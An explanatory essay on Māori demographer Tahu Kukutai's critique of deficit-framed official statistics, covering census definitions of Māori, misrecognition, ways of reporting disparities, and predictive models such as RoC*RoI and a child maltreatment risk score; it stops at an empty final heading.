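# Tahu Kukutai's critique of deficit statistics about Māori

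## Who Tahu Kukutai is and how Māori came to be counted

Tahu Kukutai is a Māori demographer and a professor at the University of Waikato in New Zealand. She argues that official statistics present Indigenous peoples largely as a list of problems, such as poor health, unemployment and imprisonment, and that this picture shapes both public opinion and policy. Critics use the term "deficit data" for statistics that describe a people mainly by what it lacks or where it does worse than others. Kukutai accepts that the inequalities are real and should not be ignored. She objects to how officials choose what to count and how they explain the gaps they find, and to how little say Māori have in either.

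In December 2025 she gave written evidence to the Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission of inquiry that New Zealand's Parliament created in 1975. The Tribunal investigates Māori claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. Most of the Tribunal's recommendations do not bind the government. In *Brief of Evidence of Professor Tahu Kukutai* (Kukutai, 2025), she traces her ancestry to Ngāti Tiipa, Ngāti Māhanga, Ngāti Kinohaku and Te Aupōuri, and lists a doctorate in sociology from Stanford, 25 years of population research and more than 100 publications.

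New Zealand's national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, gave Kukutai its Te Rangi Hiroa Medal in 2025 for research on Indigenous demography and data sovereignty. Its announcement, *2025 Te Rangi Hiroa Medal* (2025), credits her with co-editing the first scholarly work to develop the concept of data sovereignty for Indigenous peoples, *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: Toward an Agenda* (2016). Her co-editor was John Taylor, a researcher on Indigenous population statistics in Australia. Kukutai has also built her own data sets. With her hapū (sub-tribe), Ngāti Tiipa, she set out to reconstruct its ancestral population from about 1750 to 1900, using records that the families gathered themselves.

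Kukutai defined Māori data sovereignty for the Tribunal as the inherent rights and interests of Māori in the collection, ownership and application of Māori data. In this definition, Māori data covers any digital or digitisable information about, from or connected to Māori, including information about places and the environment. Elsewhere, "data sovereignty" often refers to the country where data are stored and the laws that apply there. Kukutai (2023), in *Indigenous data sovereignty*, rejects that meaning as too narrow because it assumes that the nation state is the rightful authority. She is a founding member of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, which has called for Māori governance across the whole official data system.

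Kukutai has presented much of her critique with Maggie Walter, a Palawa (Tasmanian Aboriginal) sociologist from the University of Tasmania. Walter wrote *Indigenous Statistics* (2013) with Chris Andersen, a scholar of Métis identity in Canada, and in 2016 she coined "5D data" for statistics about Indigenous disadvantage. She and Kukutai both use official statistics in their own research and have sat on advisory committees to their national statistics offices.

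### What the census is for, and who is Māori in it

The New Zealand census matters to Māori for practical reasons. In *Census 2018 and Implications for Māori*, Kukutai and Cormack (2018) explain that planners use it to place schools, hospitals and roads, and that population estimates based on it supply the denominators for birth and death rates. A rate is wrong if Māori are defined or recorded differently in its numerator and denominator. Poor recording of Māori in birth and death registrations led officials to underestimate Māori birth and death rates for many years. The census also affects iwi (tribes) financially, because the allocation of fisheries assets under a 2004 law relied on iwi population figures from the 2001 census.

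The count also affects Parliament. New Zealand has separate Māori electorates, and voters of Māori descent choose whether to enrol in those or in the general ones. To set the number of Māori seats, officials first calculate a Māori electoral population:

Māori electoral population = (voters on the Māori roll ÷ all enrolled voters of Māori descent) × people of Māori descent

In 2013, the Māori roll had 256,212 voters and the general roll had 203,640 voters of Māori descent, so 55.7% of voters of Māori descent were on the Māori roll. Multiplying that share by a Māori descent count of 755,598 gave 420,990.

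That electoral count of Māori descent was one of three official figures for New Zealand's Māori population in 2013. Statistics New Zealand's *2013 Census QuickStats about Māori* (2013) gives the other two as 598,605 people by ethnicity, which refers to cultural affiliation, and 668,724 by descent, which refers to ancestry. The electoral figure is higher because statisticians added a proportion of the roughly half a million residents who answered "don't know" or gave no valid answer about their descent.

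Most people who report Māori ethnicity also report Māori descent, and vice versa. In 2013, 561,333 people reported both. Another 107,391 people, about one in six of those who reported Māori descent, did not report Māori ethnicity.

A footnote in Kukutai and Walter's joint work mistakenly gives a different descent figure for 2013, 643,977. That number is from the 2006 census, as Statistics New Zealand's *QuickStats About Māori* for that year confirms. Their ethnicity count of 598,602 is three lower than the published one, a trivial difference in data that the agency randomly rounds to protect confidentiality. Their argument doesn't depend on either number.

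### How officials decided who was Māori

The first Māori census took place in 1857–58, and officials counted Māori separately from settlers until the 1950s. For much of that time, the people being counted did not define themselves. Early census collectors decided informally who was Māori, based on some mixture of descent, customs and way of living, according to a history quoted in the Ministry of Social Development's *First attempts at a Māori Census*. Riddell (2000), in *‘Improving’ the Māori*, reports that enumerators in 1896 described 39,854 people as Māori, about 5% of the population, and 5,762 as "half-castes" living either as Māori or as Pākehā, the term for New Zealanders of European origin.

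Kukutai (2011), in *Māori Demography in Aotearoa New Zealand*, ties the counting of half-castes to a colonial policy of racial amalgamation. Officials expected Māori to disappear into the settler population, and measured progress by the ratio of half-castes to "full-bloods". In the report on the 1906 census, the Under Secretary of Native Affairs wrote that many people thought Māori would end up absorbed into the European race, and that the rise or fall in half-castes would show whether it was happening. Kukutai sees this as an early case of a government choosing a category to track its own goal for a people. The forecast was wrong, and the Māori ethnic group grew by almost 40% between 1991 and 2013 alone.

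From 1926 the census asked Māori for their proportions of ancestry, and officials classed those who reported half or more as Māori. In 1961 the Hunn Report, a government review of the Department of Maori Affairs, documented how inconsistently laws and statistics used blood and ancestry to define Māori. It proposed raising the threshold in steps, which would have limited the number of people able to benefit from public policy. Ian Pool, then a young demographer, replied in a 1963 paper that only cultural self-identification made sense, since "half or more Maori blood" had little to do with how Māori saw themselves. Kukutai largely revisits Pool's paper in her 2011 article.

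Statisticians took decades to stop classifying Māori by fractions of blood. Accounts differ on when this ended. Kukutai and Cormack date it to 1981, but according to *Census question regarding ethnicity, 1916–2006*, an entry in the government's online encyclopedia, Te Ara, the 1986 form still included a question on fractions for people with more than one origin. By 1996 respondents could tick as many ethnic groups as they wished. The 1991 census had added a question on Māori descent, which served electoral law, and one on iwi, which came out of a plan to give resources to Māori through their tribes. The census kept the iwi question after Parliament repealed the law behind that plan.

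The census form included several measures of being Māori, and Kukutai compared them in her doctoral research. She placed people on a spectrum from a "core", who reported Māori descent, an iwi and Māori as their only ethnicity, to a "periphery", who reported only Māori descent. In each census she examined, the core was the most disadvantaged group on a wide range of socio-economic indicators and the periphery the most advantaged. A statistician who defined Māori by sole ethnicity would therefore tend to publish a larger gap with other New Zealanders than one who used descent, even though people's circumstances were the same.

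Kukutai treated the spectrum as a device for analysis, not a description of real social groups. She also tested the idea behind it using Te Hoe Nuku Roa, a long-running survey of Māori households. Identifying as Māori generally predicted outcomes less well than particular ties did, and those ties did not all predict outcomes in the same direction. Growing up in a Māori-speaking home before the 1970s was associated with worse socio-economic outcomes, but speaking Māori well did not appear to be. The sample she analysed shrank from 656 people to 422 over three waves, so these results are suggestive at best, but they count against interpreting a gap between ethnic groups as the effect of being Māori.

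### From non-recognition to misrecognition

Australia's approach was cruder. Its 1901 constitution excluded "the aboriginal race" from official population figures until a referendum in 1967. Kukutai and Walter (2015), in *Recognition and indigenizing official statistics*, point out that the authorities still collected data on Aboriginal people and used it to monitor a population they presumed was dying out. The 1971 census was the first five-yearly census to include Indigenous Australians in the totals, based on self-identification.

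Kukutai and Walter use the term non-recognition for the older problem, in which the state leaves a people out of its statistics. Their central historical claim is that the more pressing problem in both countries is now misrecognition, in which the state counts a people but uses categories and measures that do not fit how that people understands itself. They take the term partly from Andersen's work on the Métis, whom Canadian law and statistics treated as a "mixed race" population. That label made it hard for the Métis to press political claims as an Indigenous people. Kukutai and Walter see a similar problem in New Zealand, where most statistics still frame Māori as an ethnic group despite the questions added in 1991. Ethnic minorities can ask for services that suit their needs, but a people with recognised rights can also ask to share in the decisions, which is what Kukutai and Walter want.

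To judge whether a statistic misrecognises people, they ask: "For whom are Indigenous statistics functional; for what purpose; and in what context?" By functional they mean useful to a particular user, which an accurate number may not be. Iwi leaders, for example, might reasonably want to know what proportion of their people live within the tribe's customary boundaries. Official data show this only indirectly, because the agency's statistical areas do not match tribal ones. The census also records the iwi that people report, while a tribe keeps a register of enrolled members, so for some iwi the two populations differ markedly in size and make-up. In Perth, 1.6% of residents identified as Aboriginal in 2011. The census could not show how many of them were Noongar, even though the Noongar, the traditional owners of that land, were negotiating native title claims with the state government at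 the time.

These examples are persuasive about the particular gaps they describe, but they don't show how well official statistics serve Indigenous users overall, which Kukutai and Walter did not try to measure. They concede that the New Zealand agency, which runs the Te Kupenga survey of Māori wellbeing, has done more than its Australian counterpart, and they apply the charge of misrecognition to Australia in particular.

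The move from one problem to the other is also less complete than the two labels suggest, because many people still go uncounted. Kukutai and Walter report that the Australian census missed an estimated 17.2% of Indigenous people in 2011, up from 11.5% in 2006, though part of that rise may be due to a better check on the count. The net undercount of Māori roughly doubled, from 3.1% in 2006 to 6.1% in 2013.

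Non-recognition is still common in much of the world. Kukutai told the Tribunal that, of the countries that have Indigenous peoples and held a census in the 2010 round (2005 to 2014), only 45% identified those peoples in it. The figure comes from a master's thesis she supervised, Mullane-Ronaki's *Indigenising the National Census?* (2017), which compared national censuses from 1985 to 2014 and found that the number of countries identifying Indigenous peoples had grown. The thesis counted a country if its census asked about Indigenous identity in some form, or merely offered the name of an Indigenous people as an answer to a question on ethnicity, ancestry or language. Because this test was lenient, some of the 45% may well misrecognise the people they count.

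New Zealand passes that test easily. Yet in her Tribunal evidence, written for an inquiry into the Crown's treatment of Māori women, Kukutai describes how people can disappear from published statistics even after they have been counted. Agencies record both ethnicity and gender in nearly all their data, but often publish results by only one or the other. For instance, the official website on membership of public sector boards has figures for women and figures for Māori, but none for Māori women. She regards this as a form of statistical erasure, and fixing it requires no change to the census form.

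### The works behind the critique

- **2011:** Kukutai reviews fifty years of Māori demography and asks for whom the official categories exist.
- **2012:** Kukutai and Taylor, in *Postcolonial profiling of indigenous populations*, describe Indigenous communities in Australia and New Zealand that responded to the limits of official statistics by producing their own.
- **2015:** Kukutai and Walter set out the claim of misrecognition and five principles for correcting it.
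- **2016:** Kukutai and Taylor publish their edited book on Indigenous data sovereignty.
- **2018:** Kukutai and Cormack examine what a low census response would mean for Māori.
- **2023:** Kukutai and six co-authors publish the Māori Data Governance Model, a framework for public agencies. In December Kukutai contrasts it, in the journal *Science*, with the production of "deficit" data for government agendas.
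- **December 2025:** Kukutai tells the Waitangi Tribunal that Māori should have authority over Māori data.

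## How statistics come to present Māori as a problem

Kukutai and Walter argue that a series of ordinary decisions can leave readers thinking that an Indigenous people causes its own troubles. They do not accuse statisticians of publishing false numbers. In their account, government agencies ask the questions that they need answered. Analysts then compare the answers with those of the non-Indigenous majority, and use one average for a people who differ widely among themselves. The resulting statistics leave out historical and institutional causes, and agencies use them to decide what to ask next. Most of their examples come from Australia, so it is less clear how well the argument fits New Zealand.

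### From the question to the story

Kukutai and Walter's main example is the National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Social Survey (NATSISS). The Australian Bureau of Statistics created it partly in response to a 1991 royal commission on Aboriginal deaths in custody, and ran it four times between 1994 and 2014. By their account, three of the 2014 survey's seven objectives were about making the data useful to government agencies, for example by providing estimates for each state. The other four were about disadvantage and the government's "social inclusion" policy. None reflected aims that Indigenous people had set for themselves. The Bureau consulted a round table of community representatives but was free to reject their advice.

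Such priorities leave gaps. Walter's *Data politics and Indigenous representation in Australian statistics* (2016) gives the example of a housework study based on HILDA, a large national household survey. The study found that Indigenous couples seemed to share housework more equally than other Australian-born couples. But the survey had too few Indigenous households to make the result reliable, and Walter knew of no other data set that could be used to check it. She asks why the government thought household life important enough for an expensive national survey, but did not pay for an Indigenous sample big enough to analyse.

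In the same chapter, Walter introduced the term "5D data" for data on difference, disparity, disadvantage, dysfunction and deprivation. She accepts that agencies must keep collecting figures on inequality but objects that they collect so little else. Her opening evidence is a Google search for "Indigenous statistics", whose first ten results all dealt with inequality. The search illustrates her point but is not a survey of the data agencies hold.

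Analysts then need a comparison group, and they usually choose the non-Indigenous population without naming or describing it. Kukutai and Walter think this treats the majority as the norm and everyone else as a departure from it. Some of the best New Zealand evidence for this comes from Chapple (2025), an economist and critic of ethnic statistics. For an article in *Policy Quarterly*, Chapple counted words in 19 "long-term insights briefings", which government agencies publish on future trends and risks. Europeans were 68% of the population in the 2023 census but received only 2% of the mentions of the four main ethnic categories. Māori were 18% of the population and received 63%.

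Walter (2022), in *Exploring and Researching the Indigenous Life Course*, goes further, writing that comparison with non-Indigenous people always leads to the conclusion that Indigeneity is a disadvantage. Her own housework example counts against "always", because in that comparison Indigenous households were more equal than non-Indigenous ones. The trouble seems to come from comparing people only on outcomes that officials already regard as problems.

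A single average for each group hides the differences within it. In Australia, one question on Indigenous status covers more than 500 distinct nations. Kukutai's earlier census research showed that the size of the gap between Māori and non-Māori depends on whom the analyst counts as Māori.

Kukutai and Walter use the 2011 edition of *The Health and Welfare of Australia's Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander People* to show how statistical reports leave out causes. Its section on the determinants of health and welfare listed low school retention, poor housing and behavioural issues. They write that it did not examine Aboriginal poverty as a structural issue, even though research had found Aboriginal people to be the poorest in the country wherever they lived. Policymakers who read such a list will tend to try to change individuals' behaviour, such as by encouraging healthier lifestyles, and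 overlook the institutions those individuals deal with.

Walter has since given a numerical example. In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty – changing the story Australia tells about itself* (2026), a profile from the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, she describes work on a long-running study of more than 1,200 Indigenous children. Poverty, family structure and similar factors accounted for only 5% of the variation in children's wellbeing. When her team added questions on safety, bullying and the school environment, the share rose to more than 50%. This supports her point that analysts can't find institutional causes if nobody asks about institutions. It doesn't prove that schools cause most of the variation, because being bullied or feeling unsafe is close to being part of low wellbeing, and a strong correlation is to be expected.

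Walter's essay *The voice of Indigenous data* (2018), in the magazine *Griffith Review*, describes a cycle in which findings about deficits prompt agencies to collect more data about deficits. The 2015 paper's evidence is that NATSISS had changed little in twenty years. That fits the cycle, but statisticians also keep questions the same to measure trends. New Zealand's Te Kupenga survey, which asks Māori about culture and family wellbeing, shows that an agency can break the cycle.

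The 2018 essay also sets out a related list of failings under the acronym BADDR:

- **Blaming:** data that rate Indigenous people against the "normal" Australian.
- **Aggregate:** data available only for whole states or the nation.
- **Decontextualised:** data on individuals and families without their social setting.
- **Deficit:** data designed to capture problems and serve government priorities.
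- **Restricted:** data that only government agencies can use.

In the workbook for an Indigenous Data Sovereignty Masterclass (2024), Walter and Bobby Maher changed the R to "Reductive", meaning data that treat Indigenous identity as a yes-or-no variable that explains outcomes. The older version, unlike the five steps, included the problem that communities often cannot get the data they need for planning. Kukutai uses "5D data" in joint work and credits the term to Walter.

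### One outcome, reported several ways

Suppose that some harmful outcome affects 8% of Māori and 4% of everyone else. All the rates in this example are invented.

Suppose an outcome affects 8% of Māori and 4% of other people. A journalist could accurately write that Māori are twice as likely to be affected, or that the gap is 4 percentage points, which is 40 extra people in every 1,000. The journalist could also write that 92% of Māori are unaffected, compared with 96% of others. If Māori are 18% of the population, as they were in 2023, about 70% of the people affected are not Māori. The first statement makes the outcome sound like a Māori problem, while the last suggests that a programme for Māori alone would miss most of the people who need it.

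*Considerations for Māori Data Analyses*, a 2023 report by McLeod, Harris and colleagues for Te Aka Whai Ora, the Māori Health Authority, uses figures for two diseases to show why analysts should give both the ratio between two groups' rates and the gap between them. Hospitals admitted Māori men for cardiovascular disease at 1.58 times the non-Māori rate, a gap of 1,203 admissions per 100,000 men. For acute rheumatic fever, a much rarer disease, the Auckland rate for Māori was 82 times the rate for European and other residents, but the gap was only 8.1 cases per 100,000 people. A reader who saw only the ratios could wrongly conclude that rheumatic fever puts more Māori in hospital than cardiovascular disease does.

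Adjusting the rates can change the comparison again. The Māori population is younger than the rest of the population, so analysts often recalculate rates as if both groups had the same mix of ages. They can do the same for income. In the table below, which uses invented figures, 50% of Māori and 40% of others are under 30, while 60% of Māori and 20% of others have low incomes. Every row starts from the same overall rates of 8% for Māori and 4% for others.

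| Who is most affected | Māori rates | Others' rates | Others' overall rate with the Māori mix | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 12% under 30, 4% older | 7% under 30, 2% older | 4.5% | 1.8 |
| Older people | 4% under 30, 12% older | 1% under 30, 6% older | 3.5% | 2.3 |
| People on low incomes | 10% low income, 5% higher | 8% low income, 3% higher | 6.0% | 1.3 |

Adjusting for age can therefore shrink the ratio or enlarge it, depending on the outcome. Adjusting for income is harder to interpret, because the calculation can't show which of two readings is correct. Half of the original 4-point gap disappears once the others are given the Māori mix of incomes, and an analyst might conclude that poverty matters and being Māori matters much less. But McLeod and colleagues treat differences in income and education as results of colonisation and racism. If they are right,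 adjusting for income removes part of the effect that Kukutai and Walter want explained.

### Evidence that the framing does harm

In their chapter for reporters, *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: Implications for Data Journalism*, Kukutai and Walter claim that 5D data shape how the majority understands Indigenous peoples, and that the media spread that picture. They cite *The Portrayal of Indigenous Health in Selected Australian Media* (Stoneham, Goodman and Daube, 2014), which analysed 335 articles on Aboriginal health from 2012 in three newspapers and the ABC's online news. It rated 74% of the articles as negative, 15% as positive and 11% as neutral.

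Kukutai and Walter wrongly describe this as seven negative articles for each positive one. The shares give a ratio of about five to one, so the coverage was still heavily negative. The piece they cite, Stoneham's own summary in The Conversation, *Bad news* (2014), doesn't contain the seven-to-one ratio. They may have divided by the figure for neutral articles instead, which gives a ratio close to seven to one.

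Their use of the study overstates what it shows about deficit statistics. It measured the tone of articles, whether or not they contained statistics, and did not measure what readers came to believe. Its common negative topics included deaths in custody, and an article on that subject may well blame the police or prisons.

Walter put questions to a national sample of 2,699 Australians in 2007 and left out the 34 Indigenous respondents. About 46% of the rest knew no Aboriginal people personally, and only 9% mixed with them regularly. She argues that 5D data let people feel sure of their knowledge of Aboriginal people without knowing any. In the same survey, 58% rejected the idea that Aboriginal people now receive equal treatment, but only 45% agreed that continuing disadvantage justified extra government help.

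In her statistical model, education and place of residence predicted attitudes, but knowing Aboriginal people made no significant difference. The model explained about 11% of the variation in attitudes. None of its variables recorded which statistics or news reports people had seen, so it can't show that deficit data changed anyone's mind. Researchers could test this directly by showing randomly chosen groups the same inequality described in different ways, then asking whom they blame and which policies they support.

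The evidence for a link to policy is no stronger. *Journalism and Indigenous health policy*, which describes a research project on Australian media and policymaking from 1988 to 2008, asserts that public discussion of Indigenous issues as "intractable" has concrete effects on policy. But coverage and policy both respond to events, so it is hard to tell how much one influences the other. The claim that deficit framing shapes opinion and policy is plausible, but this evidence is weak.

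### The case for disparity figures

Many people who work for Māori health would object that they need figures on inequality to expose injustice and win resources. New Zealand's bowel cancer screening programme, which originally invited people aged 60 to 74, is a good example. McLeod and colleagues report that 58% of bowel cancers in Māori women were diagnosed before the age of 60, compared with 27% in non-Māori women. Part of that difference reflects the younger Māori population, but a starting age of 60 still missed most of the cancers in Māori women. In 2022 the programme extended eligibility to Māori and Pacific people from the age of 50.

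Heart disease statistics show how comparing Māori with non-Māori can reveal a failure by the health system that Māori figures alone would not. In the mid-2000s, Māori aged 35 and over had procedures to restore blood flow to the heart at about the same rate as non-Māori (a ratio of 1.08). But Māori were dying of the disease at 2.51 times the non-Māori rate, so similar procedure rates meant they received much less treatment relative to need.

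McLeod and colleagues also answer the charge that comparison holds up Pākehā as the standard. They argue that measuring inequality lets Māori monitor whether the Crown is respecting their rights. They quote earlier Māori researchers, who wrote that Māori want to remove disparities "not to become Pākehā, but as an expression of full citizenship". The two main comparators they describe are all non-Māori, which is common and often simpler to use, and people who report only European ethnicity, which compares Māori with the most socially privileged group. They want analysts to have a clear reason for their choice and to understand who is in the comparator group, which deals with much of the complaint about an unstated norm.

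Kukutai and Walter replied in 2015 that officials should keep reporting inequality but describe and interpret it differently, with the relationship between Indigenous peoples and the state as part of the explanation. This largely answers the objection. It also narrows their critique, because the fault then lies mainly in how agencies describe and interpret comparisons and in what data they fail to collect. Walter's later claim that comparison always makes Indigeneity look like a disadvantage is harder to reconcile with this narrower critique.

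In her Tribunal evidence, Kukutai warned that "deficit" analysis can stigmatise or blame Māori women. She also said that the lack of separate figures for them makes it harder for decision-makers to justify spending on structural inequities. Her answer depends on who has authority over the figures as well as which statistics are chosen. She did not ask the Crown to collect more data or to publish every breakdown openly.

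### The case against ethnic comparisons

Chapple objects to the heavy use of ethnic categories for other reasons. He counted mentions of eight social categories in 19 briefings. By the totals in his table, the names of the four main ethnic groups made up about 87% of these mentions. He gives 89%, which is the result if the general word "ethnic" is included. The word "socioeconomic" appeared only 24 times across all the briefings, and never in the Ministry of Health's. The imbalance of attention is striking, although a mention of Māori may refer to the language or an institution, with no comparison of outcomes.

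He argues that the briefings reduce people to ethnic averages and ignore the variation within each group. More than half of Māori also report another ethnicity, but official tables usually put them in a single Māori category. People also move between categories. Between the 2001 and 2006 censuses, the inflow to the Māori category was 12% of its original size and the outflow was 10%. The gap between two groups' averages can therefore change because the people in the groups have changed.

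Kukutai could accept most of this. She and Walter also object to averages that imply everyone in a group is alike, and her doctoral research examined variation within the group. Chapple proposes that agencies publish the spread within each group and the overlap between groups, and he advises warning readers that a difference between ethnic groups does not show that ethnicity caused it. Both measures would help with the problem Kukutai and Walter describe.

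Chapple also sees deficit thinking in a measure based on culture. Te Puni Kōkiri, the government's main adviser on Māori policy, wrote in its briefing that whānau wellbeing depends on balancing achievement in wider society with achievement in te ao Māori, the Māori world. Chapple says this treats Māori who do not put te ao Māori first as deficient. He cites research Kukutai co-wrote, which found that high whānau wellbeing did not depend on a person's engagement in activities that sustain te ao Māori. He overreaches when he concludes that there is no evidence te ao Māori matters for whānau wellbeing, since the finding concerns individuals' activities and their own ratings of their whānau. But his argument is a fair warning that a measure meant to replace deficit data can set a new standard by which some Māori are judged deficient.

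Chapple and Kukutai disagree about why officials should single out Māori at all. Chapple thinks emphasising Māori difference may breach public servants' duty to be impartial, and suspects that it encourages groups to compete for resources. He wants more attention to income and to what people in different categories have in common. The Treaty of Waitangi, which plays no part in his argument, is central to Kukutai's because she regards Māori as a people whose rights do not depend on whether their average outcomes differ from anyone else's. In her terms, treating them as one ethnic category among several would be misrecognition.

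This disagreement affects how analysts should count someone who is both Māori and European. Chapple would report such people as a separate group wherever there are enough of them, because that respects the answer they gave. McLeod and colleagues would normally count them as Māori when monitoring the Crown, because its obligations to them are not reduced if they also report another ethnicity.

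## How deficit data enter policy models and algorithms

Government agencies also use records about Māori to build models that help staff decide whom to investigate, assist or watch. In their chapter for journalists, Kukutai and Walter warn that if an algorithm's rules target problems that are more common among Indigenous people, "the problematic Indigene will be the target". They trace official profiling of Indigenous peoples back to colonial surveillance, but say it has become increasingly automated and hard for outsiders to inspect. Walter and six co-authors made a similar argument in a 2020 article on big data and open data.

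Part of this claim is arithmetic. A rule that selects people with a certain problem will select a larger share of any group in which the problem is more common. Most of the people selected may still be from outside that group, as in the earlier invented example, where an outcome was twice as common among Māori but most of the people affected were not Māori. Selection may also bring help instead of suspicion.

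Kukutai and Walter's more serious claim is that algorithms will make existing inequalities worse, but they are inconsistent about how sure they are. They write that the new practices "may unintentionally entrench existing inequalities", then that the likelihood of injustice "rises exponentially". They cite one article on digital social policy and give no figures.

They also wrote a 2018 paper on artificial intelligence for the Australian Council of Learned Academies. Walsh, Levy and colleagues (2019) based part of the council's report, *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence*, on that paper. In that part, Walsh and colleagues explain that Indigenous families may share resources in ways that electronic transaction records don't show, so an analyst could wrongly class them as vulnerable. They add that an algorithm can affect Indigenous people disproportionately even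 if it contains no information about who is Indigenous.

### From a record to a decision

To build a predictive model, analysts collect agency records of past cases, such as benefit payments and convictions, and choose a recorded event to stand in for the outcome they care about. They can't observe child abuse directly, so they might use a social worker's finding that abuse took place. Software then works out which facts tended to come before that event and uses them to give each new person a score. The agency sets a threshold, and staff act on the cases above it. Their actions create new records, which analysts may later use to update the model.

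The choice of event matters because officials never detect every case. Leaving aside mistaken findings:

recorded rate = true rate × share of cases detected

When the recorded rate of a problem is 6%, the records alone can't show whether 6% of people have it and officials find all of them, or 10% have it and officials find 60% of them.

New Zealand's best-known collection of such records is the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI). Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, links records from health, education, tax, welfare, justice and other agencies, and removes names before approved researchers can use them. Researchers use the IDI to study groups, not to make decisions about individuals, so it influences policy mainly through findings about which groups are at risk. *Māori and the Integrated Data Infrastructure* (Greaves, Lindsay Latimer and colleagues, 2023) lists deficit-framed work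 among the IDI's main problems for Māori, along with consent and barriers to access. The IDI's contents encourage such work because child protection and justice agencies mostly record people when something has gone wrong.

### How a model can reproduce unequal detection

Suppose that 10% of people in each of two groups, A and B, have some problem, but officials detect 60% of the cases in group A and only 30% of those in group B. The records will show rates of 6% and 3%. A model trained on these records that uses group membership will rate people in group A as twice as risky as people in group B, even though the true rates are equal.

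The agency might respond by deleting group membership from the data. But suppose detection differs because officials watch some districts more closely, and most of group A lives in those districts.

| | Closely watched districts | Other districts |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of cases detected | 70% | 20% |
| Recorded rate | 7% | 2% |
| Share of group A living there | 80% | 20% |
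| Share of group B living there | 20% | 80% |

A model that uses only a person's district gives scores of 7% in one district and 2% in the other. Removing group membership leaves the average scores unchanged, at 6% in group A and 3% in group B. It also does not reduce accuracy, because the two groups have the same recorded rate within each district.

If the agency acts on every score above 5%, it will flag 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The threshold turns a twofold difference in the records into a fourfold difference in who is flagged. The agency will flag 7,200 people in group A and 1,800 in group B who do not have the problem. The model would still look accurate when checked against later records, because those records have the same gaps in detection.

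Next, suppose staff investigate the people they flagged, and detection in the closely watched districts rises from 70% to 90%. The recorded rates become 7.6% for group A and 3.4% for group B. Nobody's behaviour has changed, but the new records seem to confirm that the agency was looking in the right place.

This feedback is not inevitable. If staff offered effective help and the true rate in the watched districts fell to 6%, the recorded rate there would drop to 5.4% even with the better detection. The true rates of the two groups may also differ, which would make some of the gap in scores correct. To check, the agency needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own detection, such as a confidential survey. It also needs to know who belongs to each group, so deleting ethnicity from its files would make the problem harder to find.

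### The reconviction score

New Zealand's Department of Corrections built a score called RoC*RoI (Risk of Reconviction, Risk of Re-Imprisonment) and described the method in *Over-representation of Māori in the criminal justice system* (2007). The developers used the histories of tens of thousands of people convicted in the 1980s to see who was convicted again within five years. The strongest predictors included age, sex, number of previous convictions and time spent in custody. Corrections used the score to choose higher-risk offenders for rehabilitation programmes.

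The original formula also included ethnicity. According to the NZ Herald, it automatically gave Māori a higher score than non-Māori offenders with a similar background and crime. Tom Hemopo, who had objected when Corrections introduced the system, took a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal in 2002 on behalf of the iwi Ngāti Kahungunu. Before the hearing in December 2004, Corrections changed the formula so that ethnicity no longer affected the prediction.

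Corrections reported that setting ethnicity to zero reduced the original model's overall accuracy by only 2%, and that removing ethnicity after an update with newer data made no measurable difference. The department also compared scores with outcomes for people who left prison or began community sentences in 2003/04, and reported an "almost perfect correlation" between scores and rates of reconviction or re-imprisonment. This means that groups with higher scores had higher rates, but it doesn't show that the score was right about each person.

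Corrections also reasoned from these tests that if ethnicity adds nothing to the prediction, courts must be giving equivalent sentences to Māori and non-Māori offenders whose cases are otherwise alike. That may be true of the sentencing decision itself, but the tests can't rule out bias in the records that the model uses. Those records include previous convictions and prison terms, which depend on earlier decisions by police and courts. In the invented example, too, deleting group membership did not reduce accuracy, although officials had detected cases unequally from the start.

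The Waitangi Tribunal reported in October 2005. In its summary, which the news site Scoop published as *Offender Assessment Policies Report* (2005), the Tribunal found no evidence that RoC*RoI disadvantaged any Māori person or group. The change to the formula had already removed the most obvious ground for complaint, and Hemopo put less emphasis on the score at the hearing.

The Tribunal did find breaches of the Treaty over a different tool, the Māori Culture-Related Needs assessment. Staff gave it only to offenders who identified as Māori, and it was meant to show which programmes would help them. Hemopo argued that it treated positive aspects of Māori culture and family as causes of crime. The Tribunal called the tool groundbreaking, but faulted Corrections for developing it without consulting Māori communities and for how it monitored the effects. The Tribunal couldn't tell whether the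 tool had harmed anyone, because there was no reliable way to measure its effects, but thought it unlikely that the tool had led to longer sentences. It wanted an independent evaluation urgently.

RoC*RoI is therefore good evidence of unequal treatment in the original formula, but not of resulting harm. Kukutai and Walter do not mention RoC*RoI in their journalism chapter, nor does the part of the Academies' report based on their paper.

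In a later report, *Tū Mai te Rangi!*, the Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown had breached the Treaty by failing to prioritise reducing the high rate of Māori reoffending compared with non-Māori. Māori then made up about half of prisoners but 15% of the population. Figures on inequality, which critics might call deficit data, helped show that the government had failed Māori.

### The child maltreatment model

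In *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2013) built a model to find families who might need early help. They used linked welfare and child protection records for 57,986 children whose families had started receiving a benefit before the child turned two. The model used 132 variables to predict whether officials would confirm maltreatment by age five.

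The model scored a child with a confirmed finding higher than a child without one about 76% of the time. Among the 10% of children with the highest scores, 48% had a finding by age five. A service that visited all of these families would reach many children at risk. It would also visit slightly more families without a finding than with one, though some of those without may have had problems that officials missed.

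The researchers left ethnicity out of the model because it added little once they had included socio-economic risk factors. Walsh and colleagues point out that Māori children were much more likely to be exposed to those factors, so the model could still affect Māori disproportionately. This case is the main New Zealand example in the part of their report that draws on Walter and Kukutai's paper, and the closest thing to a comment by Kukutai on either system.

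The model predicts a decision by officials, so how those officials treat Māori affects its predictions. Māori were about 40% of the children reported to child protection services but 60% of those whom officials decided to remove into foster care. Walsh and colleagues treat bias in the system as one of several possible explanations and say the causes are poorly understood. Differences in the severity of cases could also produce this pattern. If bias explains part of it, the predictions of a model trained on confirmed findings will reflect some of that bias as well as the real risk.

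An ethical review of the model found that Māori were over-represented in the high-risk group. It warned that officials might watch Māori families too closely and remove children who were not at risk. It recommended involving Māori at every stage, from design to evaluation. In 2015 Anne Tolley, the minister for social development, stopped a proposed study that would have scored newborn babies and then waited to see whether the predictions came true. In this case, both the harm to Māori families and the benefit were predicted rather than observed.

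### The case for prediction

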